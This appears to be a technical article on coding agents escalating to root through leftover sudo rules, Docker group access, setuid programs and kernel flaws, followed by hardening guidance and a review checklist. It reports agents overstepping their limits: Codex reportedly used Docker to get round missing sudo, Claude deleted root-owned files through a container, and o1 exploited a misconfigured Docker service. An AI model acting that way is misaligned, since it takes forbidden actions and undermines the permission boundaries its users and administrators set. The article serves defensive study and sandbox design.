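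These figures probably understate what models can do now. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote that the strongest models of February could barely develop exploits even with most defences turned off. They expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has since described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models it has released for cybersecurity work.

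A developer can block a model from using an ability it has. Wang and colleagues ran their tests under special access programmes, with the usual safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it ran any commands in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress in the rest. An open request for an exploit is fairly easy to detect, but the use of a misconfiguration would probably be harder, because an agent that starts a container halfway through a coding task looks much like any other agent that uses Docker.

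### New flaws

Models have also found previously unknown routes to root. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra discovered several flaws in a hardened operating system in expert-led tests and combined them to get from an ordinary account to root. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. It also worked out privilege-escalation attacks on Linux without human help.

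Outsiders could check Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that let any local user become root on most Linux distributions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel* reports that Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with Xint Code, the company's AI tool for analysing source code. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) also describes the analysis as AI-assisted. A human researcher was in charge, as when ZeroPath's tool found a missing check in sudo. Both cases are good evidence of what a specialist can do with an AI tool, but weaker evidence of what a coding agent would do alone.

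Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also different skills, and a developer can encourage one more than the other. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and it blocks the model from generating exploits.

Some agents in ExploitGym looked for other flaws without being asked. GPT-5.5 gained forbidden access in 210 tasks but used the assigned flaw in only 120 of them. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. When agents used a different flaw, they had usually come across a more useful one close to the assigned flaw. In a few cases, the agent decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the software for another. Wang and colleagues note that agents may already have known about some flaws in these older versions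 rather than discovering them during the tasks.

A coding agent in the middle of a job is unlikely to start by searching for new kernel flaws. Happe and colleagues cite interviews in which professional testers said they never look for new flaws when trying to escalate privileges, because they don't have the time. An agent could spend more time than a tester, but using a leftover sudo rule or access to Docker would still be much quicker and less likely to crash the machine.

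### Behaviour without instructions

The agents in these benchmarks are told to break in, so the scores are a reasonable guide to prompt injection, where an attacker supplies the goal, if the model obeys the injected text. They are a poor guide to an agent that is only trying to finish a developer's task, because it would have to think of privilege escalation itself and then decide that it was acceptable.

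Developers' own disclosures come closer to this. Marchand and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI's o1 found a misconfigured Docker service on the machine hosting a hacking exercise and used it to read protected files. Anthropic has reported that its models took offensive action against real systems during cybersecurity exercises, although they were trying to solve the exercise throughout. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' capabilities and risks, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures of this kind.

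In these incidents, the models went beyond the limits of an exercise, but they had already been assigned to attack something, which a request to repair a failing test doesn't involve. The incidents show that a model can treat the boundary of a task loosely, but not how often a coding agent would become root to get around a missing permission.

### The Codex report of May 2026

The best-known account of an agent doing this in ordinary use is a May 2026 post in which a user said Codex had found a "workaround" for not having sudo on the user's PC. A Hacker News submission of the post drew 169 comments in about six hours.

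The original report of Codex's "sudo workaround" was a screenshot on social media, and retellings differ. Shahin writes in *What Codex's 'sudo workaround' actually means for production agents* that Codex noticed that membership of the docker group amounts to root, "added itself", and carried on as if it had root. Most Hacker News commenters assumed the user's account was already in the group, so Codex only had to use Docker.

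The commenters' version is much more plausible. Adding an account to the docker group normally requires root, so an agent that could do it would not have needed Docker. The user's own description, a workaround for missing sudo rights, also fits an account that already had Docker access.

The difference affects what would have prevented the incident. Shahin, who is developing a product that restricts agents' actions, suggests a policy that forbids agents from modifying group memberships. That restriction would not have applied if the user was already in the group. The policy would also forbid agents from escalating their user ID, but software enforcing this would have to recognise that a request to the Docker daemon can have the same effect.

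A screenshot also leaves out much of the context, and commenters wanted to know what the user had asked for. Some thought using Docker would be fine if the user had asked Codex to restore a particular system file, but alarming if Codex had decided to change the file while debugging something else. At least one assumed the user had turned off Codex's approval prompts. If the user had instead approved the command, the report would be better evidence of prompt fatigue than of how Codex behaves.

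A single user's report can establish at most that something happened once, on one machine. This one is credible because every step in it is known to work. Docker documents the power of the docker group, and in tests by Normann and colleagues, Opus 4.7 solved a case of the same kind in all ten runs. Those tests had already shown that models can use Docker to become root. The report adds an example of an agent apparently doing so without being told to, but one example can't show how often that happens or whether Codex is more prone to it than other agents.

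Other people in the discussion described similar experiences. One wrote that Claude had tried to delete files owned by root, found that sudo didn't work, and removed them through a Docker container. Accounts like this make it less likely that the Codex report was a fluke or a misunderstanding. However, they can't tell us much about how often this happens, because people are more likely to post about an agent that surprised them than about one that stopped and asked for permission.

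A controlled test could measure how often agents use such a route. Researchers would give agents ordinary programming tasks in which one step needs a permission they lack, on machines where Docker or a sudo rule offers a way around the restriction. They would record whether each agent stopped, asked or used the route. They would also need to vary the instructions, since an agent may behave differently if the developer has explicitly told it to stop and report permission errors.

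### "These are old administrator mistakes"

Many people said the Codex report contained nothing new. An early commenter in thunderbong's thread said that installing Docker always brings up a warning about the docker group. Another had used the same method by hand more than a decade earlier, with a manager's permission, after the manager forgot to grant sudo rights on a shared server. On this view, the problem is a badly configured machine, and it doesn't matter whether a person, a script or an AI model exploits it.

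The objection is correct about the flaws. None of the routes in Happe and colleagues' benchmark depends on AI, and a good human tester can find most of them.

Reliability and price are clearer advantages for agents than speed. Opus 4.7 never failed, and a success cost 18 cents. Agents are usually said to be faster, more persistent and more numerous than people, but the evidence for speed is weak for misconfigurations. The human tester spent only about five minutes on each case, and the published scores for Opus 4.7 are in rounds, not minutes.

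Older software is a more informative comparison than people. Conventional tools for automatic privilege escalation solved between 8% and 25% of the same cases. ChainReactor, a more advanced program that plans chains of steps, found a plan for only one of the 12. Such programs follow fixed rules, so they can't, for example, read a stored email and realise it contains a password. Before language models, exploiting most of these mistakes took a skilled person.

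Persistence varies widely between models. In SandboxEscapeBench, Opus 4.5 kept trying until its budget ran out in every run it failed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failures. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 often stopped after judging a flaw unusable. Persistence helps only if the model is capable enough. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

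The best-supported argument is that many attempts together succeed on more flaws than a single attempt does. Jang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 through their Linux tasks five more times, with example code. It solved about 10 of the 25 tasks in an average run, but 21 at least once. Different models also succeed on different flaws. In ExploitGym, no model exploited more than 157 of the assigned flaws within two hours, but 239 were exploited across all the runs, including the longer ones.

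Repeated attempts are less useful on a single laptop than in a benchmark, where researchers reset the machine after each failure. On a real machine, failed attempts can leave log entries or cause a crash. The number of attempts matters more across many machines. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden route to root in one session out of 10,000. A single developer would probably never see it happen, but a company whose staff start 5,000 sessions a day would have one case every two days on average.

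Administrators have long put developers in the docker group because they trusted them, and often the developer could use sudo anyway. One commenter defended the practice on these grounds, saying that Docker access gave an intruder little that the account didn't already offer. That reasoning assumes that only the trusted developer acts through the account, which is no longer certain once a coding agent uses it too. An arrangement that was tolerable for the developer alone can therefore become a mistake when an agent is added, however capable the agent is and even if no settings change.

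If the routes are old, as the objection says, then so are the ways to close them, and these work against agents too. Removing a sudo rule or blocking access to a daemon stops an agent from using it. Kernel flaws are harder to eliminate, but two standard protections cut the successes of the two best models in ExploitGym from 34 to 11.

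## How can a team keep the sandbox and remove the privilege?

A team can keep the sandbox if everything that needs root finishes before the agent runs its first command, or stays where the agent can't reach it. Some ways of doing this have almost no drawbacks, while others take away tools that an agent uses every day. It makes sense to start with those that have the fewest drawbacks and turn to a virtual machine if the agent still needs Docker or root to do its job.

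### Finish the privileged work first

The best option is to do every job that needs root from outside the agent's environment before the agent starts, as Bolin's 2025 change did for the Codex container's firewall. The team then doesn't have to word a sudo rule carefully or protect a script from the agent.

The drawback is mostly reduced flexibility. Many firewall scripts look up the IP addresses of permitted websites once, when they run. If a site later moves to a new address, the agent can't reach it until someone outside the container runs the script again. The team also needs control over how the container starts, so if an editor normally starts it, someone may have to add a step outside the editor.

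### Give the agent its own account

A separate account for the agent normally starts without the groups and sudo rules that the agent would inherit if it ran under the developer's account. An administrator has to create the account, but only once. The agent also can't read the developer's private keys if the key files' permissions exclude other users.

Giving the agent its own account makes sharing files more awkward. The agent needs write access to the project, and its account owns the files it creates, so the developer may be unable to edit them until someone sets up a shared group. The agent also can't use the developer's saved logins, so the team has to issue separate ones. This is extra work, but it lets the team cancel the agent's access without locking out the developer.

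An agent with its own account can still write code that a more powerful user later runs. Anthropic warns that this can happen if a sandbox allows writes to shell start-up files or to folders that hold programs. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from changing several kinds of file in the project folder, including shell start-up files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. The sandbox can't protect every script this way, because editing scripts is part of the agent's job. If a developer runs the project's installer with sudo after the agent has edited it, the agent's changes run as root, so developers should read such changes first.

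### How no_new_privs works

Before Linux 3.5 added the no_new_privs flag, the kernel protected setuid programs from their callers with what its documentation calls "ad-hoc fixes", such as blocking callers from tracing them. The flag is a general solution. When it is set, a setuid program gains no rights when it starts, so a caller gains nothing by tricking it.

The setuid bit, its equivalent for groups, and capabilities attached to a program file have no effect in a process with the flag or in any process it starts. Security modules such as AppArmor also don't relax their limits when one of these processes runs a new program.

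The flag doesn't stop a process that already has root privileges from switching to another account. It also doesn't stop processes from receiving open files that other programs send them over a socket. According to the documentation, security modules might not tighten their limits while the flag is on, so an administrator should set it for the agent, not for every service on the machine.

The main drawback of setting the flag is that sudo and any other tool that relies on setuid stop working. For containers, the technology blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends setting the flag with Docker's option and removing all capabilities.

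The flag works best when the agent has its own account. According to the kernel documentation, if every process under a user ID has the flag, that user can't gain rights by attacking setuid programs directly. An attacker would first have to take over something that runs without the flag. An agent's account can meet this condition, but developers' own accounts rarely can because developers need sudo.

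### Why the order matters

A setuid sandbox launcher needs to gain root's rights when it starts, and the no_new_privs flag prevents that. If a coding agent's software sets the flag before starting setuid bubblewrap, bubblewrap runs as an ordinary user and can't build the sandbox on a machine that blocks user namespaces.

System call filters also affect the order, because an ordinary process must set the flag before it can install one. The kernel requires this because a filter stays in force when the process starts another program. Without the rule, a user could start a setuid program whose system calls failed in unexpected ways. A sandbox that uses a setuid launcher therefore has to start the launcher first, then set the flag, then install the filter.

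Codex's public source code shows one way to do this. OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support*, the change that introduced the bubblewrap design, runs each restricted command in four steps:

1. A Codex helper starts bubblewrap without setting the flag.
2. Bubblewrap builds the restricted file tree and starts a second copy of the helper inside it.
3. If the command's network access is restricted, the second copy sets no_new_privs and installs a filter that blocks network calls.
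4. The second copy replaces itself with the agent's command, which inherits all these limits.

A comment in the code gives the reason for the delay: "Many `bwrap` deployments rely on setuid". The helper sets the flag only if it needs the network filter or the user has chosen Codex's older Landlock-based design. Zerobox, a separate project based on Codex's sandbox code, has the same condition and comment.

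This leaves a smaller gap than it seems to because, according to McVittie, bubblewrap always sets the flag. But if a user gives Codex unrestricted access to both files and the network, the code in that change doesn't start bubblewrap or set the flag, so a command can use any sudo rule that the account has.

A filter can also block actions that the no_new_privs flag allows. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, which describes the sandbox as of April 2026, explains that when Codex sends a command's traffic through a proxy, the filter stops the command from creating Unix sockets. The command then can't open a new connection to Docker's socket.

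However, a strict filter applied to a whole container can stop bubblewrap from running inside it. The filter that tianpan.co recommends for agents, for example, blocks mounting and the creation of user namespaces, and bubblewrap needs both. Codex avoids the conflict by installing its own filter after bubblewrap has set up the sandbox.

In July 2026, *Implement LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NNP_ON_EXEC* (Suess, 2026) proposed a kernel feature for software that depends on a setuid launcher, such as setuid bubblewrap. The feature would delay the no_new_privs flag so that one setuid program could gain its rights but no later program could. By August the proposal had changed. *Implement LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NO_NEW_PRIVS* (Suess, 2026) describes a version that sets the flag as soon as Landlock's limits are in force.

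Bubblewrap 0.12.0 and later no longer accept the setuid bit, so the conflict with setuid doesn't arise there. It can still affect a team that uses an older version or another setuid launcher. If a sandbox works only without no_new_privs, it probably depends on a setuid program, and the team should find out which one.

### Leave out setuid programs the agent doesn't need

A setuid program is harmless to the machine if only processes with no_new_privs can start it. But a developer may open a second terminal in the agent's container without the flag, or exempt a command from the sandbox. Removing the program, or just its setuid bit, protects the machine in those cases too.

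Removing setuid programs from a container has little downside, since hardly anyone changes a password or attaches a disk there. A team that builds its own container image can remove them after installing everything else. It should check for them again whenever the image changes, because a new package can add one.

Removing setuid programs is more likely to break something on a laptop. Rootless Docker, for example, needs two helpers, newuidmap and newgidmap. A reasonable compromise is to leave the distribution's standard programs in place and look for ones added later, such as an old copy of bubblewrap that someone made setuid.

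### Put the whole agent in a virtual machine

An agent that becomes root in a virtual machine controls the guest, a simulated computer with its own kernel, but not the host that runs it. A flaw like Copy Fail would have given the agent root only in the guest. A team can therefore let the agent install system packages or use sudo there without giving it those rights on the developer's machine.

The agent can even use Docker without access to the host's Docker daemon. OSTechNix describes Docker Sandboxes, a tool that runs each agent session in a small virtual machine with its own private daemon, where the agent can build images and start test databases. The University of Cambridge's guide to the tool calls this boundary "materially stronger" than a container's, because an attacker has to break out of virtualization that the processor helps to enforce.

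Docker is too optimistic when it advises developers to let such agents "run free" on the grounds that they can't harm the computer. An agent can still damage a project folder shared with the virtual machine or misuse any login stored inside it. Virtualization software also has flaws.

The other drawback is overhead. Anthropic rates the isolation of a correctly configured virtual machine as excellent, but its performance overhead as high and its complexity as medium to high. It rates the isolation of its own sandbox software as good and the overhead as very low. For a developer who only wants an agent to edit code and run tests, a virtual machine may not be worth the overhead and setup. It is a better choice for an agent that needs root or Docker, or one that works unattended on code from strangers.

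### The launcher on the host

A program on the host has to create the virtual machine, and it may run as root. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services, runs small virtual machines. Its companion program, the jailer, puts extra limits around each virtual machine in case an attacker breaks out of it.

In January 2026, AWS announced a flaw in the jailer that could let a user overwrite any file on the host (AWS, *CVE-2026-1386*, 2026). When the jailer starts, it copies files into a folder prepared in advance. A user who could write to that folder could plant a link there and redirect the copy, according to Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE (*CVE-2026-1386*, 2026). The attack worked only if the jailer was running as root. INCIBE rates the severity 6.0 out of 10.

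The flaw affected Firecracker 1.13.1 and earlier, and 1.14.0. AWS fixed it in 1.13.2 and 1.14.1, and advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to let only trusted users into the folder. AWS's own services already restricted access this way, so the flaw didn't affect them.

The attacker here is a user on the host, so an agent confined to the guest couldn't have exploited the flaw. An agent running on the host under the developer's account could have, if the developer had write access to the jailer's folder. The error resembles bubblewrap's August 2026 flaw, except that the jailer wrote the misplaced file with root privileges.

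Root in the guest still carries a small risk. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described a memory error in Firecracker that an attacker could exploit only with root in the guest. The attacker could crash the virtual machine or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. The error affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, including both versions that had fixed the jailer in January. A team that uses virtual machines therefore has to keep updating the launcher and should give the agent root in the guest only if the work requires it.

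### A review checklist

A reviewer should check privileges from inside the agent's environment. On Linux, a running process keeps the groups it started with, so an agent may still have access to Docker after an administrator has removed the account from the docker group. The developer has to log out, log back in and restart the agent for the change to take effect. The NoNewPrivs line in the kernel's status information for each process shows whether no_new_privs is on.

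| Item | What to check | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Which account runs the agent, and what else uses that account | An ordinary account that only the agent uses |
| Groups | Membership of docker, or of any group that grants administrator rights | None |
| Sudo rules | Every rule that applies to the account, including rules that packages have added | None, or one fixed program whose files and inputs the agent can't change |
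| Setuid files | Each setuid program the agent can start, and why it is there | Only programs that someone can justify, with no_new_privs on for the agent |
| Capabilities | Those of the agent's process, of root in its container, and of individual program files | None for the agent, and no CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the container |
| Mounted sockets | Docker's and containerd's sockets, and local services that take commands without a password | None within the agent's reach |
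| Patch levels | The kernel now running, sudo, the sandbox launcher, and the container or virtual machine software | Versions with current security fixes, and a restart since the last kernel update |
| Failure to start | What the agent does if the sandbox can't start, or if a command fails inside it | It stops, or asks a person |

Version numbers can mislead, because distributions often add a security fix to an older version without changing its main number. The distribution's security notices are more reliable.

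The last item needs a practical test, because a missing sandbox may produce no error. On a spare machine, the reviewer can leave out a package that the sandbox requires and see whether the agent still runs commands. Claude Code still runs them unless the failIfUnavailable setting is on. That setting also makes Claude Code refuse to start on native Windows. Codex shows a warning at start-up if it falls back on its built-in copy of bubblewrap, or if bubblewrap can't create user namespaces. Bubblewrap can't work on the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 1), so Codex refuses to run commands that need the sandbox there.

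A team can also stop Claude Code from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false. Otherwise, a permission rule that lets a command run without a prompt also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A developer who wrote such a rule to save time may not realise this. Even when the setting is false, explicitly exempted commands still run outside the sandbox.

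Anthropic advises developers to ask Claude to run the test commands, because commands that developers type at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs its agent in a development container, under an ordinary account called dev. A sudo rule lets dev run a firewall script as root without a password. The container has CAP_NET_ADMIN, the network capability that the script needs. The team has also mounted the host's Docker socket in the container and given dev access to it, so the agent can start test databases. The host's Docker daemon runs as root.

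The agent can reach three standing privileges, which carry very different risks. The socket amounts to root on the host. The sudo rule is a possible route to root in the container. The network capability lets root in the container remove the firewall, but dev can't use it without becoming root first.

| Change | Standing privileges left | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3: socket, sudo rule, network capability | None |
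| Remove the Docker socket | 2: sudo rule, network capability | The agent can't start databases or build container images |
| Run the firewall script from outside, then remove the rule and sudo | 1: network capability | Nobody can refresh the firewall from dev's account |
| Install the firewall from a separate, short-lived container | 0 | The container no longer sets up its own firewall |
| Turn on no_new_privs | 0 | Any setuid tool that the team adds later won't gain root |

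The team should remove the socket first, because it is the only one of the three that gives direct control of the host. A launch script can start the test database in its own container before the agent begins, and connect the two containers through a private network. The agent can still run its tests this way. Building container images is harder to replace, and the team may have to leave it to a build server.

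Next, the launch script runs the firewall script as root from outside, and the team removes sudo from the image. If a permitted website changes its address, the developer has to run the launch script again.

The agent's container still has the network capability at this point, though the agent has no permitted way to use it. To remove it, the launch script can instead give the capability to a second container that shares the first one's network. The second container installs the firewall rules and exits, and the rules stay in force because they belong to the shared network. But a developer who opens the agent's container directly from an editor, without the launch script, gets no firewall, so the agent should refuse to start in that case.

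The last step is to turn on no_new_privs. It doesn't change the count, but it protects against a setuid program that someone adds later. A developer who needs root in the container to fix a problem can still get it from outside, through Docker.

Turning the flag on first would have been a mistake. Sudo would have stopped working, so the firewall script would have failed at start-up. Unless the launch stopped there, the agent would have had an open network connection and still had the Docker socket.

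If the agent has to build container images itself, the team can move it into a virtual machine with a private Docker daemon. The agent then has one standing privilege in the guest, access to the daemon, and none on the host. This setup runs somewhat slower, uses some extra memory, and adds a program to the host that the team must keep up to date.
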